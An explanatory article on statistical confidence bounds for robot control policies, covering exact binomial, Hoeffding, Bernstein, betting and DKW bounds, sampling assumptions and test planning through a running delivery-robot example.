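# High-confidence guarantees for learned robot control policies: what frequentist bounds can and cannot promise

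## What a statistical guarantee on a robot policy says

A robot's control policy is the rule that turns its sensor readings into actions. On a wheeled robot, for example, it might turn camera images and wheel speeds into steering and motor commands. A learned policy is often a neural network, and a training program sets its many adjustable numbers from human demonstrations or trial and error. Engineers can rarely predict from those numbers how the robot will behave in a new place, so most of the evidence comes from running the robot and counting successes. *Robot Learning as an Empirical Science* (Kress-Gazit, Hashimoto and colleagues, 2024) describes the success rate, the percentage of runs that succeeded, as the dominant metric in robot learning. Most studies use roughly 20 to 40 trials, according to *Reliable and Scalable Robot Policy Evaluation with Imperfect Simulators* (Badithela, Snyder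 and colleagues, 2025).

A success rate measured over 40 trials may be well above or below the robot's success rate in later use. A statistical guarantee accounts for this error by giving a bound on the robot's future performance and a stated confidence in that bound.

### Terms and a running example

In this field, an environment is everything outside the policy that affects a run. *PAC-Bayes Control* (Majumdar, Farid and Sonar, 2020) gives as examples an obstacle field, the wind gusts that push a drone about, and the object that a robot arm tries to grasp. A rollout is one run of the policy in one environment, from start to finish. Each rollout receives a score between 0 and 1. In a pass/fail task, the score is 1 for success and 0 for failure. Some papers instead use a cost, where lower is better.

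The environment distribution is the probability distribution assumed to produce both the test environments and the future ones. Nobody has to specify it explicitly. Majumdar and colleagues assume only that it exists and that their example environments are a random sample from it.

Suppose a company wants to run a delivery robot across a city. Its testers draw 200 sites at random from those the robot will serve and send the robot once to each, and it fails at 4. The observed failure rate is 2%. Using the binomial distribution of failure counts, the testers conclude with 95% confidence that the robot's true failure rate is at most about 4.5%. A certificate consists of this bound, its confidence level, the environment distribution and the definition of failure.

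### Two probabilities in one sentence

The 4.5% and the 95% refer to different random events. The failure rate ε is the probability that the robot fails at a newly drawn site. If the bound holds and the company sends the robot to 10,000 new sites from the same distribution, it should expect at most about 450 failures.

The confidence level, written 1 − δ, concerns the draw of the 200 test sites. The testers might have drawn 200 others, seen a different number of failures and stated a different bound. Write S for the test results and U(S) for the bound that the testers compute from them. The guarantee is then

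P(ε ≤ U(S)) ≥ 1 − δ, for every possible value of ε,

where the probability is over the draw of S. Badithela and colleagues define their guarantee in the same way. The failure rate ε is a fixed, unknown number, and only the bound varies.

*CORE-RL* (GS, Ravi and colleagues, 2026) proposes an acceptance test for policies bought from outside vendors. The buyer sets a maximum acceptable failure rate, such as 5%, and accepts the policy only if the upper bound is no higher. The buyer chooses the confidence level separately, based on how much protection they want against a policy passing by luck. The delivery robot passes a 5% threshold at 95% confidence, but not at 99%, where the same four failures give a bound of about 5.7%.

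### Repeating the whole test

The 95% is a long-run frequency. If the company repeated the exercise many times with the same robot, it would draw 200 new sites, count the failures and compute a new bound each time. One repetition might produce 2 failures and a bound of 3.1%, another 7 failures and a bound of 6.5%. Frequentist calibration means that, over many repetitions, at least 95% of these bounds are true.

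If the true failure rate is 5%, the bound is too low whenever the robot fails at 4 sites or fewer, which happens in about 2.6% of repetitions. If the true rate is 3%, the bound is too low only when there is one failure or none, which happens about 1.6% of the time. The company does not need to know the true rate, because the chance of a false bound is at most 5% whatever that rate is. The chance is often below 5% because failures come in whole numbers. Neyman (1977), in *Frequentist Probability and Frequentist Statistics*, makes the general point that with discrete data one can ask for "at least" the chosen confidence level when it cannot be matched exactly.

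Jerzy Neyman had set out this theory forty years earlier in *Outline of a Theory of Statistical Estimation* (1937), where he added that the repeated problems need not be alike. A laboratory that tests a different robot every week, each time at 95% confidence, can expect at least 95% of its bounds to be true over the years.

The 95% confidence level applies to all the bounds that the laboratory computes, not to a selection of them. If every robot tested truly failed at 6% of sites, about 6 in every 1,000 would record four failures or fewer and pass a 5% threshold, and all of those passes would be wrong. A customer who sees only the robots that passed therefore cannot assume that 95% of their certificates are true.

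Researchers can check calibration in simulation, where many rollouts are practical. In *How Generalizable Is My Behavior Cloning Policy?*, Vincent, Nishimura and colleagues (2024) estimated true performance on each of five simulated manipulation tasks from 1,000 rollouts. They then computed 100 bounds per task, each from 40 further rollouts. At a nominal 95%, between 90 and 97 of every 100 bounds on the success rate were true. The 90 is weak evidence of poor calibration, because a perfectly calibrated method would score that low or lower about 3% of the time and the study reports ten counts in all.

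### Three misreadings

This robot has one failure rate, which either is or is not below 4.5%, so the certificate's 95% is not the probability that the rate is below 4.5%. Nor is it the probability that this robot is safe, as many readers would assume, since safety covers more than the failures the testers chose to count. In 1937, Neyman asked whether, once the sample is drawn and the limits computed, the true value lies between them with the stated probability, and wrote that the answer is "obviously in the negative".

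Morey, Hoekstra and colleagues (2015), in *The fallacy of placing confidence in confidence intervals*, call this the Fundamental Confidence Fallacy, which means applying a probability that held before anyone saw the data to the result afterwards. They illustrate it with a procedure that takes two measurements and gives an interval containing every number if the first is larger, and an empty interval otherwise. The procedure is right exactly half the time, but anyone who sees the interval knows whether it is right, so nobody would still give it a 50% chance.

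From their one result, the testers can still conclude that either the failure rate is at most about 4.5% or the test was unusually lucky, because any higher rate would produce four or fewer failures in less than 5% of such tests. When Neyman first presented the theory, the statistician Arthur Bowley complained that people needed the chance that the true value lies within the limits, which the theory did not give them. He wondered aloud whether the confidence was a "confidence trick". Morey and colleagues, who quote the remark, think the criticism is accurate but that Neyman had a different goal, which was to control error rates over many uses. A body that certifies robots in large numbers has more reason to care about such error rates than the buyer of a single robot.

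Training in statistics does not reliably prevent the mistake. Lytsy, Johansson and colleagues (2026), in *Inferences of p-values, statistically significant results, and confidence intervals*, reviewed about a dozen studies of how people read confidence intervals, with more than 5,700 participants in total. In one study of 562 Dutch students and researchers, only about 2% recognised that all six statements about an interval were false, and the more experienced participants did no better. Other researchers dispute the questionnaire's wording, so the 2% may overstate the problem, but studies that asked different questions also found frequent errors.

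The 4.5% is a bound on the failure rate averaged over sites, not on the risk at each site. Suppose 4% of sites have a high step at the entrance, and the robot fails at all of them and succeeds everywhere else. Its failure rate is 4%, so the certificate is true, but customers at those sites will never receive a parcel. In the basic setting of Majumdar and colleagues, the robot either always fails or always succeeds in a given environment, because they count all sources of chance as part of the environment.

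The bound holds only for new sites from the distribution that the testers sampled. If they drew all 200 test sites from one district in dry weather, the bound's 95% confidence does not apply to hillier streets or to snow. Such a difference between testing and use is usually called distribution shift.

### The Bayesian alternative

Bayesian statistics does provide a probability for this particular robot, but the analyst must first describe the unknown failure rate with a probability distribution, called the prior. The test results then update the prior to give the posterior distribution. Greenland, Senn and colleagues (2016) point out in *Statistical tests, P values, confidence intervals, and power* that the prior is an additional assumption beyond those a confidence interval needs.

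Roboticists use both approaches. *Tactile Sensors Are an Effective Substitute for Wrist Cameras* (2026) uses Bayesian methods to estimate success rates for robot arms. It starts from a uniform prior, under which every success rate between 0 and 1 is equally plausible. After s successes in n rollouts, the posterior for the success rate is a Beta(s + 1, n − s + 1) distribution.

For the delivery robot's failure rate, the same prior gives a Beta(5, 197) distribution, with 95% of its probability below about 4.5%. This matches the frequentist bound, but an analyst who accepts the prior can say that this robot's failure rate is at most about 4.5% with 95% probability. Someone else may reject that prior. If earlier models of the robot failed at around a tenth of sites, a prior such as Beta(5, 45), with a mean of 10%, would be reasonable, and the same test would then give a limit of about 5.7%.

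Neyman objected in 1937 that the unknown quantity is usually a constant, so a distribution for it has no meaning, and that even when it varies, its distribution is seldom known. The 1977 paper allows more use of such distributions in routine work. A clinic that measures blood sugar in thousands of patients is dealing with a real distribution of true values, and knowing that distribution would make each estimate more precise, although the clinic never observes the true values directly. A manufacturer with test records for hundreds of earlier policies is in a similar position.

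### What the guarantee assumes

The frequentist bound needs no prior, but it requires the test environments to be independent and identically distributed (i.i.d.), meaning that the testers draw each site separately from the same distribution and no draw or outcome influences another. Vincent and colleagues list practices that break this condition, such as testing until enough good results have come in, or testing as the light changes at sunset. They recommend writing down the sampling rule and the number of rollouts before testing begins. The survey *Physical AI* (2026) adds that shared set-ups, shared operators and continuous operation can all make robot trials correlated. If a miscalibrated wheel spoils thirty deliveries in a row, those failures carry much less information than thirty independent ones.

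Exchangeability is a weaker condition, under which the data are equally likely to arrive in any order. Suppose the company tests the robot during a single week that is either wet throughout or dry throughout. The 200 outcomes are exchangeable because, before the test, every ordering of them is equally likely. They are not independent, because they all depend on the same week's weather, and a dry week could make the 4.5% bound far too low for the whole year. Exchangeability does support claims about rank. If 201 scores are exchangeable and no two are equal, the last one is the worst with probability 1 in 201. Conformal prediction, a method for building sets of likely outcomes from past errors, relies on this fact.

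The score must also have known limits, as a pass/fail score always does. Without limits, a very rare but very severe accident could shift the average score by any amount and still not appear among 200 rollouts. For a score between 0 and 1, Badithela and colleagues need no further assumption about the shape of its distribution.

Finally, the policy must be fixed before the test. The intervals in the tactile-sensor paper, for instance, do not account for the choice of checkpoint, the saved stage of training used for evaluation. Suppose the delivery company tries 20 versions of its policy at the same 200 sites and keeps the best, which fails at 4. That result may be partly luck. To still be 95% confident, the company can compute each version's bound with an error probability of 0.25% (5% divided by 20), so that all 20 bounds are true together at least 95% of the time. The bound for the best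 version then rises from 4.5% to about 6.6%. With 1,000 versions it would be about 9%.

### Fresh data and reused data

If a policy is fixed beforehand and tested on fresh sites, the bound does not depend on the size of its neural network. Each site yields a success or a failure, and the calculation uses only the number of sites and the number of failures. A network with a billion parameters and a ten-line program have the same bound if both fail at 4 of 200 sites. Vincent and colleagues note that their bounds do not depend on the dimension of the robot's state or observations and apply to any black-box policy. GS and colleagues rely on the same property in their acceptance test, because a vendor may refuse to show the buyer what is inside the policy.

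The company needs a different bound if it trains the policy on the same 200 sites that it uses to compute the bound. Training searches a vast number of possible policies for one that does well at those sites. Network size matters here because a large enough network could memorise all 200 sites, record no failures there and fail almost everywhere else. The bound therefore has to allow for every policy that training might have chosen, just as it had to allow for the 20 versions, but a neural network has far too many possible settings to count one by one. PAC-Bayes bounds, which Majumdar and colleagues apply to robots, replace the count with a penalty that grows as training moves a random mixture of policies further from the mixture chosen before seeing the data.

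## Choosing what to guarantee: the environments, the score and the unit of trial

Before testing the delivery robot, the company has to decide which number to bound, where the test sites come from, and what counts as one trial and as a failure. Each choice can change the verdict on the same robot. Making these choices after seeing the results would invalidate the stated confidence level, just as keeping the best of 20 policy versions would.

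### The quantity

With a pass/fail score, the average is the success rate. A graded score leaves more to choose, because two policies can have the same average but different failure rates. Suppose a delivery scores 1 if the parcel arrives on time, 0.8 if it arrives late and 0 if it never arrives. A cautious policy is on time at half of all sites and late at the other half. A fast policy is on time at 90% of sites and never delivers at the other 10%. Both have an average score of 0.9.

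| Quantity | Cautious policy | Fast policy |
|---|---|---|
| Mean score | 0.9 | 0.9 |
| Probability that a new site scores at least 0.75 | 100% | 90% |
| Probability that a new site scores at least 0.95 | 50% | 90% |
| 5% quantile (the score that at least 95% of sites reach) | 0.8 | 0 |
| 20% quantile (the score that at least 80% of sites reach) | 0.8 | 1 |
| Mean of the worst 10% of sites | 0.8 | 0 |

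The cautious policy is better for a company that must avoid losing parcels, and the fast one is better for a company that sells punctual delivery. A bound on the mean would not help either company choose between them.

Two of these quantities have names from finance. Vincent, Feldman and Schwager (2023), in *Guarantees on Robot System Performance Using Stochastic Simulation Rollouts*, define them for a cost J, where lower is better:

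VaR_τ = the smallest y for which P(J ≤ y) ≥ τ

CVaR_τ = 1/(1 − τ) × the integral of VaR_γ from γ = τ to γ = 1

Value at risk (VaR) is a quantile of the cost. Conditional value at risk (CVaR) is the average cost over the worst fraction 1 − τ of outcomes, which is the ordinary mean when τ = 0.

The choice also affects how much testing the company needs. A bound on CVaR, like one on the mean, requires a known worst possible cost. A quantile doesn't depend on how large the costs beyond it are, so its bound needs no such limit. At 95% confidence, the quantile bound in Vincent, Feldman and Schwager can bound the 95% quantile of cost with 59 rollouts, while their CVaR bound for the worst 5% needs 600 rollouts before it falls below the worst possible cost. Testers can create a limit by clipping large costs, but the bound then applies only to the clipped cost.

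A company that cannot settle on one quantity can bound the whole distribution of scores, as Vincent, Nishimura and colleagues do. They argue that a policy with a good average may have an unacceptable tail of poor results. They prefer one policy to another only if it is at least as likely to reach every possible score. Neither delivery policy meets that condition. Covering every score at once loosens the bound on each. With 200 rollouts and 95% confidence, their method adds about 8.6 percentage points to the observed proportion at every score. Four failures in 200 would give a failure-rate bound of about 10.6%, instead of 4.5%.

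Finally, the company could promise that the next single delivery will score at least, for example, 0.8. The 95% is then usually a probability taken over both the draw of the test sites and the new delivery together, so it replaces the two separate probabilities in a failure-rate certificate.

### The unit of trial

Travelling to 200 sites is expensive, so suppose the testers draw 20 sites at random and run the robot ten times at each, and it succeeds all 200 times. If they count 200 independent trials, they will conclude with 95% confidence that the failure rate is at most 1.5%. But if the outcome depends only on the site, as it would with a high step at the entrance, the other nine runs at each site repeat the first result. The testers then have 20 independent results with no failures, which gives a bound of 13.9%.

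The mistake also invalidates the confidence level. If the robot always fails at 5% of the city's sites, a random draw of 20 sites misses all the failing ones about 36% of the time. Each time, the testers would report a false bound of 1.5%, although a 95% procedure should give a false bound in at most 5% of tests.

Most cases lie somewhere between identical and unrelated runs. *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (2026), which deals with test prompts written from shared templates, gives the standard correction. For n runs in groups of m, the effective number of trials is

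n / (1 + (m − 1)ρ),

where ρ is the correlation between runs in the same group. For ten runs at each of 20 sites, a correlation of 0.1 reduces 200 runs to about 105 effective trials, and a correlation of 0.5 reduces them to about 36. The paper warns that putting this number into a binomial bound is only an approximation. The testers also do not know ρ beforehand.

For some learned policies, repeated runs from the same starting arrangement are very highly correlated. Kress-Gazit and colleagues tested two policies that place an energy bar on a tray, using ten starting arrangements and two runs from each. One policy succeeded in both runs at seven arrangements and failed in both at the other three. If the team had drawn the ten arrangements at random, counting 6 failures in 20 runs would give a 95% upper bound of 51% on the failure rate, while counting 3 failures in 10 arrangements would give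 61%. The other policy's two runs disagreed at three of the ten arrangements, so its repeat runs added some information.

A simple remedy is to record one score per independent draw. Badithela and colleagues did this for one of their policies by placing each object at five starting positions and averaging the results, so 60 objects gave 60 scores rather than 300. Averaging makes each score less noisy, but the resulting claim is about average performance over those five positions.

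Sometimes the independent unit is longer than a single job. In *HolidayFactory 1.0* (2026), a simulated benchmark of industrial tasks, the robot does a series of jobs without a reset, so each job starts in the state the last one left. The paper therefore recommends treating the whole run as the statistical unit or modelling the dependence between jobs. It adds that the usual corrections for dependence can be unreliable when there are few runs.

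Whether repeated runs count in full depends on the claim. If the company will only ever serve those 20 sites, all 200 runs are useful evidence about its average performance there. *When Should You Adjust Standard Errors for Clustering?* (2017) makes this point for survey data, where an analyst needs to adjust for clustering when the population contains groups that the sample missed. Robot benchmarks often pool runs across a fixed list of tasks. *Memory Without Curation* (2026) does this and notes that the pooled outcomes are not strictly i.i.d. *RoboLab* (2026) runs ten episodes per task and reports aggregate results, because a single task's success rate near 50% is uncertain by about 30 percentage points either way. Pooled results can describe a policy's average on the listed tasks quite precisely, but they are much weaker evidence about other tasks.

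### A new site or a single new delivery

Schnitzer, Jackermeier and colleagues (2026), in *Probabilistic Performance Guarantees for Multi-Task Reinforcement Learning*, distinguish sustained performance in a new task from success in one new episode. In the delivery example, a task is a site and an episode is one delivery there. If J is the robot's success rate at a site, a task-level guarantee is a lower bound on P(J ≥ B), the probability that the robot's success rate at a newly drawn site is at least B. A next-episode guarantee concerns the result of one delivery at a newly drawn site.

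Suppose robot A succeeds in 90% of deliveries at every site, while robot B always succeeds at 90% of sites and never at the others. Both have a 90% chance of completing their first delivery at a new site. If customers need a success rate of at least 85%, robot A is good enough everywhere and robot B is good enough at only 90% of sites. If they need 95%, robot A isn't good enough anywhere, while robot B is still good enough at 90% of sites.

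Schnitzer and colleagues recommend the task-level guarantee for applications such as an industrial robot in a new warehouse, where an occasional failure matters less than long-run throughput, and the next-episode guarantee where a single failure is unacceptable, as in medical decisions.

The two guarantees need different data. A task-level guarantee requires repeated runs at each site to estimate its success rate, and their two-level bound allows for the error in each estimate as well as the limited number of sites. For a guarantee about the next episode, they note that samples are independent only if each site contributes a single run. That is slightly too strict if the company only wants the overall success rate. It can average repeated runs at each site into one score, although it still has only as many scores as sites.

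Their paper calls P(J ≥ B) the policy's "safety". The term can mislead, since the quantity concerns harm only if the score does.

### The population

To draw sites at random, the testers need a list or a procedure to draw from, which survey statisticians call a sampling frame. The company might use a random number generator to pick 200 of its customer addresses. This gives every address the same weight, although some receive far more parcels than others. Suppose apartment blocks make up 10% of addresses but receive half of all parcels, and the robot fails on 10% of deliveries to blocks and 1% of deliveries elsewhere. Its failure rate is 1.9% if each address counts equally and 5.5% if each parcel does. A certificate based on a sample of addresses could be valid for the first rate, but the operations manager needs the second.

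No such list exists for many robots. To test how well a robot arm picks up varied objects, Badithela and colleagues gathered about 120, most of them toy kitchen items. They acknowledge that no large collection of real objects with matching 3D models is available, so they take the 120 to approximate the real-world distribution. They repeatedly drew 60 of the objects at random, which supports conclusions about the collection of 120. Applying the result to a working kitchen also requires judging that the toys resemble the heavier, wetter and more fragile things found there. The confidence level does not cover that judgement, and a larger sample of toys would not make it more reliable.

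A frame should also specify when and under what conditions the tests take place. Kress-Gazit and colleagues re-tested a shirt-folding policy after their laboratory was rearranged. The policy had succeeded in 13 of 20 runs before the change, but it failed in all 8 runs afterward from the same four starting arrangements. Even hundreds of runs in the original room would have sampled only one room layout.

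### The score

People who watch a robot attempt a task can disagree about whether it succeeded. Three of the same researchers saw a robot pour ice into a sink, hesitate, put the cup on the table and tip it over. Two thought it had failed and one thought it had succeeded. They recommend writing detailed criteria in advance and having someone else apply them, which makes gaps in the criteria easier to spot.

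Giving partial credit can reduce the number of rollouts needed to compare policies. In *Beyond Binary Success* (Snyder, Badithela and colleagues, 2026), comparisons of two policies on five simulated tasks took about 600 rollouts with partial credit, against about 1,300 with the best pass/fail method. However, a guarantee based on partial credit covers the average score instead of the success rate, and the two can differ widely. In a pancake-flipping test, Kress-Gazit and colleagues recorded a policy that picked up both spatulas and flipped the pancake in all 23 runs but completed the task in 4. Weighting the task's five steps equally would give the policy an average score of about 68%, compared with its success rate of 17%.

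Safety limits raise a similar problem. A policy can avoid breaking them by ending its run early, and it can complete its task by ignoring them. CORE-RL, the acceptance test GS and colleagues designed for vendors' policies, therefore counts an episode as failed if the robot misses its goal or if its total safety cost exceeds a set budget. They tested 12 policies in simulation, with 10,000 episodes each without noise, and required an upper bound of at most 5% on the failure rate. One four-legged robot missed its goal in only 1.5% of episodes but exceeded the safety budget in 99.8%. A simulated car would have passed on either criterion alone, with upper bounds of 2.0% for missing its goal and 3.4% for exceeding the budget, but it failed because its combined bound was 5.1%.

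Another car policy shows why safety violations alone are a poor score. Without sensor noise, the car always reached its goal but exceeded the safety budget in 19.5% of episodes. With heavy noise, violations fell to 13.8%, but the car missed its goal in 81% of episodes.

The combined score still depends on the budget. GS and colleagues set it at 100, although the policies trained with a safety constraint had a limit of 25. With a budget of 100, an episode with a cost of 99 counts the same as one with no cost. The score also counts a missed goal and a serious violation as equally bad. A company that cares more about collisions than about late parcels should also bound the collision rate separately.

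### A grid of noise levels

GS and colleagues also test each policy under added noise. In the main experiments, they combine three levels of noise in the sensor readings with three in the robot's actions and run 10,000 episodes for each of the nine combinations. They adjust the confidence level so that all nine bounds hold simultaneously with 90% confidence. They call the combinations that pass the 5% threshold the policy's "operational design domain", a term from automated driving for the roads, weather and speeds in which a system is meant to work.

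Each combination is a separate environment distribution with its own certificate. If the failure rate is at most 5% at every combination that passed, it is also at most 5% for any mixture of them. This is useful when the buyer does not know how often each noise level will occur.

The certificates do not cover conditions between grid points. In the car policy above, the rate of missed goals rose from 0% without sensor noise to 70% at the next level tested, and the grid does not show where between them the increase begins. Random noise is also a limited model of real faults. A muddy lens distorts every image in much the same way, and a new kind of kerb is not noise. For the car, the researchers also varied mass, friction, control delay and the layout of the scene, which covers more of what might change. They did all of this in simulation and leave real deployment for future work. The domain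 is therefore a list of simulated conditions that the policy passed, and does not yet describe places where the robot can work.

### What to write down before the first run

For the delivery robot, a written plan could be as short as this:

1. Name the exact version of the policy, and do not change it during the test.
2. Write the intended claim as one sentence, with the quantity, any threshold and the confidence level.
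3. Identify the list of sites, the dates and conditions covered, and whether each address or each parcel has equal weight.
4. State what the testers draw independently, how many runs they make per draw, and how they combine those runs into one score.
5. Define success, the time limit and the safety limits, and say how to score a run that a person interrupts or that ends early.
6. Fix the number of sites and the formula for the bound, or a stopping rule that the formula allows for.
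7. Decide which equipment faults justify repeating a run, and report every run that the testers discard.

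## Bounding a finished policy from test runs

After the 200 deliveries, the company can calculate its bound. For a fixed policy with a pass/fail score, the calculation needs only the binomial distribution, which gives the probability of each possible number of failures in n independent runs.

### The exact bound for pass/fail results

The robot failed at 4 of 200 sites. For each possible failure rate, the testers can calculate how often a robot with that rate would fail at 4 or fewer of 200 sites. If the result is less than 5%, they rule that rate out.

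| True failure rate | Probability of 4 or fewer failures in 200 |
|---|---|
| 3% | 28% |
| 4% | 9.5% |
| 4.52% | 5.0% |
| 5% | 2.6% |

The highest rate that survives is 4.52%, and this is the bound. In general, after k failures in n runs, the bound is the value of p that solves

Σ (from i = 0 to k) C(n, i) pⁱ (1 − p)ⁿ⁻ⁱ = δ.

C. J. Clopper and Egon Pearson published this method in 1934. Software usually computes the bound as the 1 − δ quantile of a Beta(k + 1, n − k) distribution.

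The bound is wrong only if the testers have ruled out the true failure rate, and the 5% cut-off ensures that this happens in at most 5% of tests.

With no failures, the equation reduces to (1 − p)ⁿ = δ. Fifty successes in 50 runs therefore give an upper bound on the failure rate of 5.8% (about one failure in every 17 runs) at 95% confidence, or 8.8% at 99%. Eighteen successes in 20 runs, an observed success rate of 90%, give a lower bound of 71.7% on the true success rate at 95% confidence. With 180 successes in 200 runs, the observed rate is the same, but the lower bound rises to about 86%.

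A common shortcut adds 1.645 standard errors to the observed failure rate, as if the count followed a normal distribution. For 4 failures in 200 runs, this gives an upper bound of 3.6%. But a robot that fails at 3.6% of sites would record four or fewer failures in about 15% of such tests, so the data do not rule out that rate at the 5% level. After 50 successes in 50 runs, the standard error is zero, so the bound is 0%. Schnitzer and colleagues warn against using such approximations in a certificate, because their true confidence can fall below the stated level in small samples.

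### The Bernoulli-KL and Hoeffding bounds

Two looser formulas are also common, partly because they hold for any score between 0 and 1. The Bernoulli-KL bound uses a measure of how far a candidate rate p lies from the observed rate p̂:

kl(p̂, p) = p̂ ln(p̂/p) + (1 − p̂) ln((1 − p̂)/(1 − p)).

The bound is the largest p for which kl(p̂, p) ≤ ln(1/δ)/n. For the delivery robot, the right-hand side is ln(20)/200, or about 0.0150, and the bound is 5.4%.

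Hoeffding's bound is simpler:

p̂ + √(ln(1/δ)/(2n)).

Hoeffding's inequality adds 8.7 percentage points to the observed 2% here, giving 10.7%. It follows from the Bernoulli-KL bound by replacing kl(p̂, p) with 2(p − p̂)², which is never larger. The two bounds are close when the failure rate is near 50%, where outcomes vary most. Near zero, Hoeffding's margin is much too wide because it is the same for every observed rate. *Estimating means of bounded random variables by betting* (Waudby-Smith and Ramdas, 2020) notes that Hoeffding derived a tighter bound of the Bernoulli kind in the same paper as his famous inequality.

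All three bounds are valid, but which one is used can change the result of an acceptance test. With a 5% threshold, the delivery robot passes on the exact (Clopper–Pearson) bound and fails on the other two. For pass/fail scores, there is little reason to use a looser bound than the exact one.

### Scores with partial credit

Clopper–Pearson no longer applies when deliveries receive partial credit. The cautious policy described earlier makes half its deliveries on time (scored 1) and half late (scored 0.8). The fast policy makes 90% on time and fails to make the other 10% (scored 0). Both average 0.9, but the cautious policy's scores vary much less. Hoeffding's bound and the Bernoulli-KL bound use only the average, so they are no tighter for the cautious policy.

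An empirical Bernstein bound also uses the sample variance V. In the version that Schnitzer and colleagues use, the lower bound on the mean is

average − √(2V ln(2/δ)/n) − 7 ln(2/δ)/(3(n − 1)).

The middle term is small when the scores vary little. The last term allows for error in the variance estimate and is large when there are few test runs.

Waudby-Smith and Ramdas instead derive bounds from an imaginary betting game. To test whether the mean score could be m, the tester starts with 1 unit of money and bets on each delivery in turn. After scores X₁ to X_t, the tester has

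W_t(m) = (1 + λ₁(X₁ − m)) × … × (1 + λ_t(X_t − m)),

where the tester must choose the size of each bet λᵢ before seeing Xᵢ. If the true mean is m, every factor averages 1, so no strategy has an expected profit. Ville's inequality, a result from 1939, then limits the chance of ever reaching 20 units to at most 1 in 20. If the money does reach 20, the tester rules out m at 95% confidence.

The tester runs the cautious policy at 200 sites and makes a constant bet of 1 against a candidate mean of 0.88. Each on-time delivery multiplies the tester's money by 1.12, and each late one multiplies it by 0.92. After 100 of each, the tester has almost exactly 20 units. Any lower candidate would have left the tester with more money, so the lower bound on the mean is 0.88.

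The table gives 95% lower bounds when the observed average is exactly 0.9.

| Method | Cautious, 50 sites | Cautious, 200 sites | Cautious, 1,000 sites | Fast, 200 sites |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hoeffding | 0.727 | 0.813 | 0.861 | 0.813 |
| Bernoulli-KL | 0.766 | 0.840 | 0.875 | 0.840 |
| Empirical Bernstein | 0.686 | 0.837 | 0.883 | 0.799 |
| Betting, constant bet of 1 | 0.834 | 0.880 | 0.892 | 0.790 |

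The constant bet works well for the cautious policy and badly for the fast one, where each missing parcel wipes out most of the money. Waudby-Smith and Ramdas instead set each bet from the variance of the scores seen so far, betting less when scores vary more. In their simulations, their intervals were much narrower than Hoeffding or empirical Bernstein intervals for skewed scores with low variance, and about the same width for fair coin flips. The method has no closed formula, so a computer has to search over candidate means, and the result depends on the order of the data. It also works for sampling without replacement, as when a company draws its test addresses from a fixed customer list and never repeats one.

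The Dvoretzky–Kiefer–Wolfowitz (DKW) bound covers the whole distribution of scores. With 95% confidence, simultaneously for all values, the true proportion of sites scoring at or below a value is at most the observed proportion plus √(ln(1/δ)/(2n)). The company can therefore decide after seeing the results whether to report the share of sites above 0.75, the share above 0.95 or a quantile. With the other methods, it would have to choose a threshold before seeing the results or correct for considering several.

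DKW also gives a lower bound on the mean, by treating the best-scoring 8.7% of the 200 results (the margin above) as zeros. The resulting deduction from the sample mean is the same as Hoeffding's if those results all scored 1, and at most half as large if the best result scored only 0.5. Schnitzer and colleagues compared the methods on two simulated running robots whose total reward could range from 0 to 1,000. DKW often gave the tightest bound with few rollouts per task, and empirical Bernstein often did with many. Hoeffding's bound was always looser than DKW's. They did not test betting bounds.

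### A randomised bound and a measure of tightness

The Clopper–Pearson bound is usually true somewhat more than 95% of the time, so it is slightly looser than it has to be. In 2024, Vincent and colleagues brought an old textbook remedy into robotics. After 4 failures, the testers draw a random number w between 0 and 1 and find the failure rate at which

P(fewer than 4 failures) + w × P(exactly 4 failures) = 5%.

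The bound is the Clopper–Pearson bound of 4.5% if w is 1, and 3.8%, the Clopper–Pearson bound for 3 failures, if w is 0. Over many repetitions, the randomised bound is true exactly 95% of the time. No other 95% bound is closer to the true rate on average, whatever that rate is.

The disadvantage is that two laboratories with identical results will report different bounds, and a dishonest one could redraw w until it got a favorable bound. The gain also shrinks as the number of runs grows. The ordinary Clopper–Pearson bound is easier to defend in a certificate that a buyer or regulator has to check.

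Vincent and colleagues' measure of tightness is useful with either bound. It is based on the shortage, the amount by which a lower bound on the success rate falls below the true rate. The average shortage depends on the unknown true rate, so they use the largest average shortage over all possible rates, which they call the maximum expected shortage. Their software finds this number by global optimisation. Given any two of the confidence level, the maximum expected shortage and the number of rollouts, it computes the third, so testers can plan a test around the precision they need. With 50 rollouts at 95% confidence, the maximum expected shortage is 11.8 percentage points.

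They applied the method to a robot arm trained to pour ice from a red cup into a sink. During training the table held no other objects. They then ran 50 rollouts in each of two changed scenes, one with another red object in view and one with added objects that were not red. With the red object, the robot succeeded 4 times, for a lower bound of 3.5%, compared with 2.8% from Clopper–Pearson. With the non-red objects, it succeeded 38 times, for a lower bound of 64.1%. A user who needs a 60% success rate could accept the robot in the second scene but not in the first.

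Vincent and colleagues also used published test results to compare two policies, RT-2 and VC-1, in three settings. In each setting they computed a lower bound for RT-2 and an upper bound for VC-1, each at 97.5% confidence, so both bounds hold together with at least 95% confidence. RT-2's lower bound was above VC-1's upper bound in all three settings. The 95% applies to each setting separately, and the guaranteed confidence that all three conclusions are right is only 85%.

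### Success rates that differ between sites

Suppose the company wants to know what share of the city's sites have a success rate of at least 80%. If the testers knew the exact success rate at 100 randomly drawn sites, and 5 of them fell short, they could treat each site as a pass/fail trial. The Clopper–Pearson bound would then show that at least 89.8% of all sites meet the standard. *High Confidence Generalization for Reinforcement Learning* (Kostas, Chandak and colleagues, 2021) had already developed guarantees for new tasks drawn from the same distribution. According to Schnitzer and colleagues, that analysis assumed exact knowledge of the policy's performance on each sampled task.

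In practice the testers can only estimate each site's rate from a limited number of deliveries, which adds error. The theorem of Schnitzer and colleagues accounts for this error. For the delivery robot, the procedure would be as follows.

1. Before testing, the company fixes the required success rate B at 80%, the overall error probability δ at 5%, the number of sites n at 100 and the number of deliveries per site at 50. It also fixes β, the probability that the bound for any one site is wrong. Schnitzer and colleagues suggest a β of about δ/n, which is 0.05% here.

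2. The testers compute a lower bound on the success rate at each site, using Clopper–Pearson at 99.95% confidence. A site with no failures in 50 deliveries gets a bound of 85.9%. One failure lowers it to 81.7%, and two lower it to 78.2%.

3. They count the sites whose bound is below 80%, which here means every site with two or more failures. Suppose there are k = 5 such sites, leaving 95.

4. They allow for the possibility that some of the 95 remaining bounds are wrong. The theorem requires only K of them to be right and counts the others as if those sites had fallen short.

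5. They solve an equation for ε, the largest share of the city's sites that could plausibly miss the 80% standard.

Written as an error budget, the equation is

P(Bin(n, ε) ≤ n − K) + P(Bin(n − k, 1 − β) < K) = δ/(n + 1),

where Bin(n, p) is the number of times an event with probability p happens in n independent trials. The first term is the chance that a random sample of n sites would include so few bad ones if a share ε of all sites were bad. The other term is the chance that fewer than K of the remaining bounds hold. Dividing δ by n + 1 allows the testers to try every value of K and keep the best result.

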